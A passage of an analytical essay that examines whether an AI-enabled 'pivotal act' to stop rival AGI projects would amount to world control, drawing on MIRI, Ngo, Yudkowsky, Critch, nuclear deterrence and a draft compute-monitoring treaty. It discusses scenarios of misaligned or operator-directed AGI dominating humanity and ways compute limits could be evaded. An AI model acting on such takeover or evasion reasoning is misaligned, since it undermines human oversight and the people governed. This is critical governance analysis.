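According to another comment under Wei Dai's post, the limited AI that MIRI turned to around 2016 was only meant to stabilise the world. Afterwards a team, probably of uploaded people, would solve the full problem of Friendliness and launch an AI that improved itself very rapidly. If so, the narrow act was the first stage of a plan whose final stage was not narrow. Defenders could say that the pause would give people time to choose something else, but that depends on whether the actor lets them choose.

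Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied to Wei Dai partly as devil's advocate. He thought the case for MIRI's plan had always been that it was very bad but every other plan was worse. He argued that a more democratic international project would probably still leave key staff able to grab world-altering power, and that if it waited for the whole world to agree, somebody else would build the AI first. Wei Dai preferred to delay AI and use the time to raise human intelligence. Byrnes showed that a critic needs a better alternative and that making a project more official doesn't remove the danger of abuse, but he did not show that MIRI's plan was legitimate.

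### What outsiders can see

Ngo's post was about the AI safety movement as a whole, not pivotal acts specifically. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, called the movement "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to take actions that significantly increase its power. His examples include raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments, keeping research secret and trying to control how people shape the values of AI systems. He stressed that this does not necessarily mean that anyone is selfish or that the strategies are wrong.

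Ngo chose this definition because outsiders can't easily check motives, and people who gather power for a good cause often do the same things as people who want it for themselves. So the rest of the world tends to judge a policy by its effect on the balance of power, even when there are good arguments for it. Ngo considered this sensible, since people often invent arguments afterwards to justify a grab for power. Someone might also believe that a person's motives are good and still not want that person to hold so much power.

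Ngo told commenters arguing about MIRI that they were missing his point. MIRI could say that it wanted power for the right purpose, a pivotal act, rather than to replace governments, but he thought the world's defences against power-seeking would work much the same way in either case. In his view, MIRI had escaped most of them only because the power it sought seemed too weird to alarm people, though some did call it a cult. Andrew Critch similarly argues in *Pivotal Act Intentions* that believing in such plans harms the institutions that adopt them.

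Several people objected that Ngo's own employer was seeking far more power than any safety group. He replied that people already took this for granted about companies, and added a note about his job to the post. A more damaging objection is that his category, structural power-seeking, is too broad to identify a seizure of power. Ngo himself says that nobody can get anything done without being structurally power-seeking to some extent. The category covers both a charity that recruits students and a company that disables the world's chips, which differ most obviously in how much power they gain and how they get it.

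It is also unclear what outsiders should compare the act with. A defender will say that if nobody acts, some other AGI project will soon hold overwhelming power or kill everyone, so the act changes the balance of power less than it seems to. Someone who doesn't believe that forecast will compare the world after the act with the world today, and will see one actor with vastly more power. The two can't agree on how much power the act gives the actor until they agree on the danger, which the actor also uses to justify the act.

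Still, Ngo's argument seriously weakens the minimalist defence. A narrow aim is, at least at the start, a matter of the actor's intentions, but other people can observe only what the actor has done and can now do. To be reassured, they would need more than a stated aim, such as a limit on the AI that they could check for themselves.

### Is a ban on one activity apolitical?

Defenders sometimes suggest that a pivotal act doesn't interfere in politics because it removes a technical danger. One LessWrong critic thinks this is the basic mistake. The critic argues that "Do not build AGIs" is a rule that restricts people's freedom, and that enforcing it with a clever machine doesn't make it a technological matter.

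The actor first has to decide what to forbid. GPUs also run video games, weather forecasts and medical imaging, so burning all of them would stop far more than AGI. A narrower ban could limit the amount of computing that anyone may use, but this would hurt developers with wasteful methods and spare those with efficient ones. A ban based on purpose would require the actor to find out what people are doing and judge what they intend. The actor would also have to decide whether to make exceptions, perhaps for cancer research, and whether to exempt its own AGI.

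The actor also cannot set a limit once and leave it unchanged. If Yudkowsky is right that AGI will take a shrinking share of the world's computing, a fixed limit will eventually let a dangerous project through, and the actor will have to keep forbidding things that were legal the year before. The ban would still have one aim, but it would restrict more of ordinary life.

Another commenter suggests that an operator might give a task AGI a command that begins, "Give me the ability to shut-down unsafe AI projects for the foreseeable future". It also asks the AI to disrupt the current world order as little as possible and to interpret everything as the operator intends. This is about as modest as such an order could be, but the operator still decides which projects are unsafe, how long the foreseeable future lasts and how much disruption is acceptable.

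By imposing the ban, the actor would also take sides on a question of values. Someone with a fatal illness might accept a considerable risk of disaster for an AI that could cure it, while a healthy parent of young children might accept almost none. The actor's choice between them might well be correct, especially if the danger is as great as Yudkowsky believes, but it would still be a political decision.

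However, many people make and enforce political decisions without ruling anyone. The World Anti-Doping Agency decides which drugs athletes may not take, and its rules apply in nearly every country. Its list is controversial and changes regularly, and a ban can end an athlete's career. Yet nobody thinks the agency governs the world, or even athletes' lives outside sport. So showing that the pivotal act's ban is political isn't enough to prove the critics' case.

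The agency's narrow power is only part of the reason. Governments and the Olympic movement fund the agency and help run it, and athletes can appeal to a separate court. If it began banning people for their opinions, its funders could withdraw their money. A pivotal act could forbid equally few things without being subject to any of these restraints.

It also matters which activity the enforcer forbids. Weber defines the state by something close to a single prohibition, that nobody else may use force without the state's permission. A government that enforced only this rule would have a very narrow aim, but it would still be a government, because it would have disarmed everyone who might resist it. A ban on doping in cycling doesn't have this effect, because the drugs are no threat to the people who ban them. If having AGI determines who wins wars, a ban on everyone else's AGI looks much more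 like Weber's rule than like a ban on doping.

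## Does the ability to carry out the act already amount to control?

Some critics focus on what the actor would have to be able to do, whatever it wants to forbid. They conclude that anyone who could stop every rival AGI project would control the world even before stopping any of them.

### The argument from capability

Governments would probably resist if somebody else tried to shut down their AI projects, and several have nuclear weapons. The act therefore has to succeed despite their resistance. An actor strong enough to do that could use the same strength to make other demands, such as a change of government or a share of a country's taxes. If it can impose whatever it likes on every state, it has power over the world. Whatever its intentions, it must have that power before it acts, because otherwise the act would fail.

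A LessWrong commenter came to a similar conclusion by asking what the team would do after destroying the GPUs. Every government would treat the team as an enemy. Unless the team could defend itself, governments would destroy it, rebuild their chip factories and resume racing with more hostility than before. So the team would need an AI that could defeat every country's armed forces. To keep society from collapsing, it would then probably have to govern, or persuade existing governments to follow its plans. The commenter thought that any real pivotal act would turn the team into "an AGI-powered world government".

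The military half of this is more convincing than the half about governing, since a team could fend off attacks without running a country's schools. But the argument from capability depends only on the military half.

The argument is weakest where it moves from one demand to all the others, because how hard a state fights depends on what it stands to lose. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call the use of AI to undermine a country's survival "trampling", and they think a government might risk nuclear war to prevent it. A government already nervous about AGI might give up its own project with much less of a fight. An actor could therefore be strong enough to close other countries' AGI laboratories but too weak to remove their presidents.

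This probably wouldn't limit the actor's power much, because governments would be unlikely to see the loss of AGI as a minor matter. If one actor kept an AGI and nobody else could have one, giving up their own AGI projects would seem to governments much like giving up their means of survival. A government that had fought this and lost would have little power left to refuse smaller demands.

### "No pivotal weak acts"

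Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of pivotal acts, supports the critics' premise about power. In *AGI Ruin*, he says that the "pivotal weak act" people keep hoping to find doesn't exist. Such an act would use an AI too weak to be dangerous, yet it would prevent any other AGI from destroying the world a year later. It would also have to be something people couldn't already do without the AI. Rival projects don't want to be stopped and are about as strong as the careful project. If the careful project can't stop them today, it will need an AI that can do things its own staff could not have worked out. He says a chatbot that posted scientifically literate arguments on Twitter might improve public debate, but it would not stop a determined laboratory.

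Part of his case is only that nobody he knows has thought of a counterexample, which doesn't prove his claim. The reasoning about evenly matched opponents is stronger, but it assumes they remain opponents, and a frightening accident could change some minds.

Yudkowsky also doubts that anyone could build an AI with only the one dangerous ability that the act calls for. Methods that let a system drive red cars, he says, also let it drive blue ones. The builders would therefore have to run a system that could kill everybody, but whose design kept it from doing so. He compares this to a nuclear reactor core, which needs constant upkeep to prevent a meltdown. He meant this as a warning about accidents, but it applies just as well to the people in charge, because they decide the system's design and instructions, and nothing else would hold it back.

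Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, quotes the passage about weak acts and agrees with it, but concludes that if the act takes that much power, no single institution should attempt it. He would rather have many states and companies each carry out part of the change, which he calls a pivotal process. His example is a worldwide system for shutting down rogue AI. In the comments, Yudkowsky asked him about the "world global dictatorship" that would have to run this system, and about what would happen to countries that refused to let it monitor their computers. Neither of them thought a small amount of power would be enough, but Critch objected to one institution holding all of it.

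### From the machine to its owners

Aligning an AI changes whom it serves but doesn't make it less powerful. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, present this as a dilemma. An AGI powerful enough to dominate humanity may do so for its own goals if it is misaligned, and if it is aligned, the people it obeys can use it to do the same, perhaps covertly or by manipulating a population into accepting them as leaders. They think it plausible that no human can be trusted with that much power. Anyone who believes that a misaligned AGI could overpower the world will have trouble denying that the owners of an aligned one could too, and defenders of pivotal acts are among the firmest believers in the danger from misaligned AGI.

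Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see ways to keep an aligned AI from being used to seize control. They call the group an AI is aligned with its alignment target. Members of the target can use the AI against everyone outside it, but if the target included every being whose interests matter morally, nobody would be outside. An AI could also be aligned with its operators' goals as they stood on one day. If it didn't follow later changes to those goals, it would be a poor tool for a long campaign of conquest.

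Neither way out suits a pivotal act very well. The act overrides people, so an AI that gave equal weight to everybody's wishes might refuse to carry it out. A task AGI keeps taking orders from a few operators, which Arbital warns is an "ongoing moral hazard". Jessica Taylor took the phrase as an admission that the plan involved "massive power concentration". She also recalled that people at MIRI thought a limited AGI could outmatch the competition even if it were far less efficient than its builders could have made it, which assumes a very large lead.

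Yudkowsky proposed that the programmers and a separate body of overseers should both have to agree before the AGI carries out any task. He insisted that this must hold in practice, which it would not if the overseers could redevelop the technology within a month so that they alone controlled it. This safeguard would make it harder for one ambitious director to declare himself ruler. It would not reduce what the two groups could do together, so a foreign government would have as much to fear from a company and its overseers in agreement as from the company alone.

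### A narrow weapon, or no force at all

In the LessWrong discussion, a defender imagined, purely as an illustration of what might be possible, machines that destroy GPUs, are extremely hard to eradicate and otherwise do very little. According to Arbital, builders could also limit a task AGI to the power its task requires, provided that they can solve the safety problems involved. An actor whose machines could only disable one kind of hardware couldn't use them to govern, for example by collecting taxes, trying criminals or finding out who was criticising it.

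The actor could still make threats, even if it didn't know how to govern. Hospitals, banks and armies also rely on advanced chips, and a government that feared losing them might give way on matters unrelated to AI. The actor would lose this leverage only if it could not redirect or recall the machines after releasing them, because giving in would then not stop them. But then it could not correct its mistakes either, and the commenter who foresaw a world government expected people to find hardware that the machines did not recognise as GPUs. To keep up with those people, the actor would need continuing control of the machines, which would also let it extort concessions on other matters.

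The actor would also still own the AI that designed the machines. If Yudkowsky is right that an AI able to drive red cars can also drive blue ones, an AI that can invent such a device for one purpose can presumably invent others. One weapon's narrowness doesn't limit its owner much if the owner can have the AI design a different one.

Persuasion looks more promising, and the same defender suggested that an AI might use propaganda to avoid angering the world's governments. If the AI only offers good arguments that governments remain free to reject, the argument from capability fails, because the actor doesn't have to defeat anyone. The drawback is that governments may reject them, as with Barten's proposed gentle foom.

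By contrast, if nobody could resist an AI's persuasion, its owner could get people to agree to anything, including things unrelated to AI, without using force. On Weber's account this could be the most complete takeover of all, because a state, as he defines it, has to make people accept its use of force as legitimate, and the AI could make them do so. The commenter accordingly counted AI propaganda on this scale as another form of world government.

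### Having power without using it

An actor could have the ability to carry out the act and decline to use that ability for anything else. Patell and Guest call this kind of policy restraint, and they think the United States should consider it. The country would have AI that let it trample others easily but would choose not to. The difference between having power and using it matters a great deal to the people who might be trampled.

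Yet Patell and Guest propose restraint because the ability is alarming in itself. Foreign governments might attack to stop the United States from acquiring it, even if it later turned out to be technically impossible. They would suspect a private company too. Patell and Guest cite a finding that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo system had mastered the board game Go, as an extension of American state power. A chapter in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) similarly warns that a state might feel an overwhelming need to strike first if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons, even on incomplete information. AI could also change the situation within weeks, whereas the two sides in the Cold War had years to learn to live with each other's weapons.

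The ability to carry out a pivotal act can change how other countries behave before anybody uses it. Although the actor could seize power, this is not yet control on Weber's account, because nobody new has claimed the right to command police and soldiers.

On Pettit's account, the unused ability may amount to control, because everyone else now depends on the actor's goodwill. One way to narrow his definition of domination so that it doesn't cover every mugger is to ask whether other people can punish the powerful party for interfering. A mugger has to worry about the police, and a nuclear state that attacked its neighbour would face sanctions, war or the neighbour's allies. It seems reasonable to say that an actor that could interfere with everybody and had nothing to fear from anybody would dominate them even if it did nothing. On this reading, whether the ability to carry out a pivotal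 act amounts to control depends on whether AGI could give anyone that sort of impunity.

### Would a lead in AGI be decisive?

Strategists discuss this in terms of what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest add the requirement that the holder could keep its position indefinitely. A pivotal act requires less, because the actor has to impose only one thing, so in principle someone could have the ability to carry out the act without having a decisive strategic advantage.

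Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that a technological lead can be decisive, using the Gulf War of 1991 as his example. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition, with a technological lead he puts at 20 to 30 years, defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a similar advantage within years, and thought it would be decisive even against nuclear weapons. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors wrote, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), that a state with a "strategic monopoly" on AI could "reshape world affairs on its own terms".

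But Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and national security, said on the podcast of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence limits what even very advanced states can impose on weaker ones. According to a written summary of the interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, if AI let a country destroy 95% of an enemy's arsenal in a surprise attack, the remaining 5% could still do unacceptable damage, and most leaders would not take the chance.

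According to a commentary published by LawAI, a legal research institute, American nuclear weapons are not on any network, so nobody can hack them directly, though the systems that transmit launch orders might be vulnerable. The sea also limits how well any sensor can hear a submarine. In the commentary's view, the most common mistake in the debate is to underrate AI, and the next most common is to imagine an AI that can do anything. The political scientist James Fearon likewise expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

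The best reply from believers in a decisive lead is that countermeasures take time to build. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) predicts that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth. A country with a lead could then quickly build what it needed to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, while the enemy struggled to build defences in time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly argues that weapons have always improved slowly enough for rival states to protect their ability to retaliate, and that AI may end that.

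Much also depends on how far behind the rivals are. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, expresses doubt that a country could become supreme by crossing some threshold a week before China. If Chinese systems always stayed nearly as good as American ones, China would probably keep its power. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives the example of an AI at level 30, which might dominate a world where everyone else had level 15 but still give its owner no decisive advantage over a rival at level 29.

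A decisive lead may be hard to get. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite evidence that AI companies reach only the second or third of five levels of cybersecurity, too low to stop a determined state from stealing a model. Rivals who saw a decisive lead coming would have strong reason to sabotage it. A company that raced ahead very fast might also lose control of its own AI, in which case no human would have the advantage. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that a state with AGI would still have to convert it into wealth, power and influence, and might sometimes fail. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) contrasts two views of what happens to an early lead. In one, rivals invest and imitate until the lead wears away. In the other, AGI lets the leader entrench itself permanently.

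Defenders of the pivotal act face a difficulty whether or not AI defeats nuclear deterrence. If deterrence holds, the actor may be unable to force a nuclear state to shut down its AI projects, and the act fails wherever such a state resists. If AI defeats deterrence, the act can succeed, but the actor then has impunity, which makes its power a form of domination even if it is never used.

The ability to stop a rival's project does not always amount to power over the rival. Nuclear weapons deter invasion better than they deter sabotage, since few governments would start a nuclear war over a wrecked data centre. Hendrycks and his co-authors have proposed that the great powers deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. Each could then cripple the other's AI work without ruling the other.

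But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that such sabotage would probably only slow AI down, because better chips and algorithms would eventually make giant data centres unnecessary. A pivotal act has to do more than that, and the actor has to avoid being sabotaged in return. The states in Hendrycks's scheme stay independent because each is vulnerable to the other, and the actor would have to escape that vulnerability.

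### How near anyone is in late 2026

Nobody appears to have this ability in late 2026. OpenAI's and Anthropic's best public models are still close together, and Chinese developers are not far behind. Anthropic says they "trail closely" and attributes this to evasion of American export controls and the copying of American models. It thinks the United States and its allies may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they stop both. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, so its policy advice needs some caution, but even Anthropic does not treat a lead of that size as already secured. Such a lead would also be much shorter than the 20 to 30 years in Aschenbrenner's example, although a year could matter far more if AI were doing the research.

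The leading developers have stronger models than the ones they have released, so a comparison of public models could miss a developer that had pulled well ahead of the others. This doesn't mean that any developer has done so, since its competitors have unreleased models too.

Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a company could carry out a pivotal act. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong, so two countries might each go to war expecting to win. CNAS allows that AGI may arrive gradually and that nobody may be able to observe the moment it arrives. A government that wanted to know how close a company was would have to rely heavily on what the company was willing to show it.

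## What would it take to keep rival projects stopped?

If an actor stops every rival AGI project, the rivals will want to start again. The actor therefore also needs an enforcement regime, meaning the monitoring and force that keep them stopped. This regime largely determines how much of other people's lives the act controls, and for how long.

### Why one act is not enough

An act that destroyed only the world's AI chips would delay rival projects for much less time than one that also destroyed the industry that makes them, because the factories could start replacing the chips at once. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty written by four MIRI researchers, estimates that if the world scrapped both, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it would take to develop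 superintelligence.

People would also remember how to build AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Trained models would survive too. Developers have published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many powerful models, and nobody can recall the copies that others have downloaded.

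Demand for AGI would persist and might grow. Companies would still want the profits, and governments that had just seen someone else's AGI shut down their projects would have more reason to want an AGI of their own. A more effective ban would also increase what a single successful cheater could gain.

### What a ban has to watch

Chip factories are the easiest target. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and ASML in the Netherlands makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print them. Inspectors would have to follow each AI chip from the factory to the building where its owner installs it. This would intrude on a few firms, although China is developing its own supply chain.

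Large data centres are also hard to hide. An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, draws 700 watts, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much power as a small city. Scher and colleagues think that authorities could easily find a site with 10,000 chips, but that finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Inspectors would need regular access to private buildings and to some military and intelligence sites.

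An inspector who finds the chips still has to learn what they are being used for. To check a training run, the inspector has to see the code and the data, which may include medical records, bank details, trade secrets or classified material.

Research is the hardest thing to watch, because a better training method may start as an idea in one person's head. The enforcer has to find out what researchers are working on, where they work and what they publish or teach. A ban that covers research therefore restricts speech as well as the use of machines.

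### Surveillance of everyone

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) considers much more extreme monitoring. Bostrom imagines humanity drawing inventions from an urn that may contain a "black ball", a technology that would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless the world changed how it governs itself. One of his examples is a way to build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and batteries. Among billions of people, a few would use it whatever the punishment, so deterrence would fail and the police would have to catch them while they were still preparing.

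Bostrom illustrates what this might require with a scheme he calls the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them, such as in most buildings and vehicles.

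As safeguards, software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation, and AI and human overseers watch the officers. Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's economic output. He thinks it might even save money by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

National surveillance would not be enough if one country refused to take part, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates, and concludes that the world would also need an institution that could compel it to take part. He says that, judged by his hypothesis alone, it would be satisfactory if one dominant superpower could impose a scheme on everyone else in an emergency, which comes very close to a pivotal act.

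He does not recommend the Panopticon. He says surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose itself on every part of life, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try something better. He does not judge the overall balance. A critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, grants that he argues for surveillance only "pro-tanto", meaning he gives a reason for it that other reasons may outweigh.

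Today's AI does not call for anything like the Panopticon, because developers need thousands of specialised chips to train a leading model, and an enforcer can watch the chips instead of the people. That would change if an ordinary computer became enough to train a dangerous model. Bostrom points out that the authorities in the Panopticon would see everything people typed, so they could catch somebody building a dangerous AI on a laptop. It is hard to think of a much milder scheme that could do this.

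### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues propose preventing superintelligence by monitoring chips and a limited number of researchers. Their draft sets up a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations (basic arithmetic steps). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Further training of existing models would have a separate limit of 10^23 operations.

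These limits are strict enough that the ban would already have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024 that took about 3×10^24 operations to train. The proposal sets a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous AI, and it describes its numbers as guesses that need further study.

The limit on chips makes the limit on training enforceable. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so someone with a smaller cluster could in theory break the ban, but it would take a long time.

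Countries would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. The authorities would use sales records, satellite images, interviews with technicians and sting operations, and might inspect aluminium smelters to check that nobody had turned one into a secret data centre. The paper predicts that monitoring would cover clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, but that finding the smallest could take two years, well beyond the draft's deadline.

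Once the chips are in place, the coalition can station inspectors and cameras at the site, rerun a sample of the owner's work to check that the owner described it honestly, and have the machines switched off if it can't verify their use. A run that needs approval can't begin until American and Chinese inspectors, both physically present, agree in writing. The run may use only methods on an approved list.

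The research rules would restrict work on better ways of training general AI, ways of spreading training across many small sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. States would have to punish violations, and the authors suggest exploring whether deliberately trying to build superintelligence could count as a crime against humanity.

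A country could request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another country, which would have to let the inspectors in within 24 hours. But the coalition's Executive Council would have to approve each request unanimously, and its only members at first are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft relies on each country's intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers to make up for this.

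The penalties begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, any member may take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. They apply to countries that never joined as well as to members. The coalition would presume that anyone who trained a model beyond the limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove intent. The paper cites the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent.

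The draft requires these attacks to be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must explain publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop. It may not use them to change a government or annex territory. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews each attack afterwards. But the Council can't easily discipline the United States or China, because either could veto its findings.

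A country may leave the organisation with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. Leaving would not free it from the ban, and it could still face attack if it then tried to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse central control over AI chips and researchers. But they argue that the present race is more dangerous, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. This is a reasonable defence of a treaty that prevents anyone from having a superintelligence. It is a much weaker defence of a pivotal act, because the actor that carried it out would have both the enforcement regime and the powerful AI.

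The actor would also lack the treaty's main advantage, which is that under the draft each country's own police and regulators look for chips at home. An actor that had overridden governments would have to force them to help, or else do the searching itself, inside countries that did not want it there. A treaty would make enforcement easier whether or not it amounted to consent, a question covered in a later section.

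### A limit that has to keep falling

A limit on computation has to fall as fast as researchers reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given capability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that this number falls to a third of its previous value each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 3^5, or 243, in five years. A limit of 10^24 operations would then have to drop to about 4×10^21 to forbid the same capabilities.

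That is less than half of the 10^22 level below which the draft requires no monitoring. By the draft's figures, sixteen H100s could do that much training in three days, and a single H100 could do it in about seven weeks. The coalition's technical body can lower the limits, but to catch training this small it would have to look for individual chips.

Existing estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of roughly 2 to 6 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests of AI systems to estimate their abilities over time, has a central estimate of about 6, and about 9 for the most efficient models, with a range from 3 to 40.

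If efficiency only doubled each year, the limit would need to fall to about 3×10^22 within five years, a level still monitored under the draft. If efficiency rose sixfold a year, the limit would need to fall to about 1.3×10^20 over the same period, and one H100 could reach that in a day and a half. The threefold rate is towards the low end of these estimates, so the problem is probably worse than the first calculation suggests.

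But these rates come from a period when researchers were free to look for improvements and had more computing power every year. A ban on research would slow progress, which is why Scher and colleagues include one. If the ban cut the gain to 20% a year (an illustrative figure), the limit would need to fall to about 4×10^23 after five years and 10^22 after 25.

The cap on computation might also slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over ten years with what researchers would have gained in small experiments. At about 10^16 operations, the gain might be only twentyfold, which suggests that many of the improvements help only at large scale. This is encouraging for a ban, but the draft's lowest threshold is a million times higher, so researchers could still learn much more within the rules than in those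 experiments.

Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. If an enforcer lowered its computing limit on a smooth schedule, another such invention could suddenly leave the limit too high.

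Scher and colleagues set the draft treaty's limit below the level they consider dangerous, so the enforcer could leave it unchanged for a while, though nobody knows for how long. If research continued at its old pace, the enforcer would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try. Their treaty avoids something close to Bostrom's Panopticon only if its limits on research work.

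### How long a ban could last

Even a well-run ban might fail in any given year. If the chance of failure is 1% each year, independent of earlier years, the ban's chance of surviving n years is 0.99^n, or about 61% for 50 years and 37% for 100. For a 90% chance of lasting 50 years, the yearly risk would have to be no more than about 0.2%.

Nobody knows the real figure, and it would change over time. It might fall as inspectors gained experience, or rise as knowledge accumulated and people forgot why they had accepted the ban. A failure would not always be a disaster, because the enforcer might discover a secret project before it succeeded.

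The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons gives a rough idea of how hard this would be. It has been in force since 1970, has 191 members, and has probably kept the number of nuclear states down. Yet India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and have nuclear weapons, and North Korea signed, withdrew and built them. The world has survived these failures, but Scher and colleagues believe it would not survive a single unsafe superintelligence.

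To make the ban last, the actor has to keep reducing the yearly risk that it fails, and the obvious way to do that is to watch more people and punish them sooner. An actor that doesn't want to control people's lives could still gradually end up doing so, as in the slow takeovers that Davidson and colleagues describe.

### Could enforcement be light, automated or brief?

Defenders can reply that such a regime would be far from a military junta, because it would be strict only with a small group and most people would hardly notice the enforcement. Under the draft treaty, people could go on using existing chatbots, and chip owners would keep their chips even if they had to move them. Few private individuals own 16 H100s, and Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden research.

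This is a good reply as long as dangerous AI needs a large number of chips. But the draft calls for the world to stop before AI can do much of the work of AI research, because after that an enforcer would also have to control how people *use* existing models. In 2025, the draft judged that this point had not clearly come. Tadepalli writes that by October 2026 companies were reporting that AI had sped up their research. A pivotal act would come later still, when at least one project had an AGI, so light enforcement would be harder than it was in 2025.

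An enforcer could automate some of the monitoring. Training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running one, so the enforcer could allow only slow connections and still let people use existing models. Engineers might also build chips that stop working unless several governments renew their licences. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure versions would take two to five years to develop. An automated system could also report only whether a run had broken the rules, so no foreign official would have to read the data.

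Automation would protect privacy better than human inspectors would. It would also remove the people who might refuse an order or expose an abuse, and whoever controlled the system could change what it looked for. The draft treaty gives whistleblowers legal protection and offers them asylum, but this helps only if someone inside the system knows what it is doing.

Perhaps the most promising reply is that the ban could be short. With the same 1% yearly risk, it would have a 95% chance of lasting five years and an 82% chance of lasting twenty. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially, though they want the option of a much longer one in case alignment is very hard.

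Arbital's example of the uploaded researchers would shorten the ban even further. If fifty people could do 27 years of thinking in a day, they would have about 800 years in a month. Their rivals could not rebuild a chip factory in that month, so enforcement would hardly matter. The example depends on a technology that nobody has, and on the researchers using the time they gained.

### Pressure inside the winning project

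Thomas Cederborg argues that people who shut down rival AI projects might not use the time they gain. In a LessWrong post, *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time*, he imagines that a limited AI has uploaded a group of people and given them unlimited time. In this scenario, the AI has removed every outside threat and keeps everyone in the group sane. It will launch a more powerful AI that acts on its own long-term goals if a majority of the group votes for it.

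These people have been enhancing their own intelligence, one group at a time. The newest and smartest group notices that the latest enhancement has changed its values. If the others find out, they can vote to take away its say, so it has a reason to get the powerful AI launched quickly, while it can still influence the details. It would probably also be good at persuading the others, for example by warning them that waiting is dangerous.

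Haste matters because the AI's goals might have a flaw that nobody has found. Cederborg's example is a version of CEV, Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that acts on what humanity would want on reflection. That version settled disagreements with a kind of parliament, and it turned out to give extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake. Cederborg says nobody noticed this for many years, although the proposal was well known.

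In his other, more ordinary scenario, a large population controls the limited AI, and a two-thirds vote is enough to launch its successor. One side has the votes today, but its share is shrinking every year, so it acts before it loses the chance. Governments similarly hurry through laws before an election they expect to lose.

Cederborg admits that his first scenario is a chain of unlikely details. He uses it to illustrate a general problem and to show that people should study the goals of a future AI now instead of counting on having time later. His general point is convincing, because although stopping rivals removes one reason to hurry, anyone who has power and expects to lose it still has another.

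For everyone outside the project, this means the length of the ban may depend on a private quarrel among the people enforcing it. Rules that made it hard for a temporary majority to act, or safe to lose a vote, would help. But they would also make it harder to correct a real mistake quickly.

### What would end the ban

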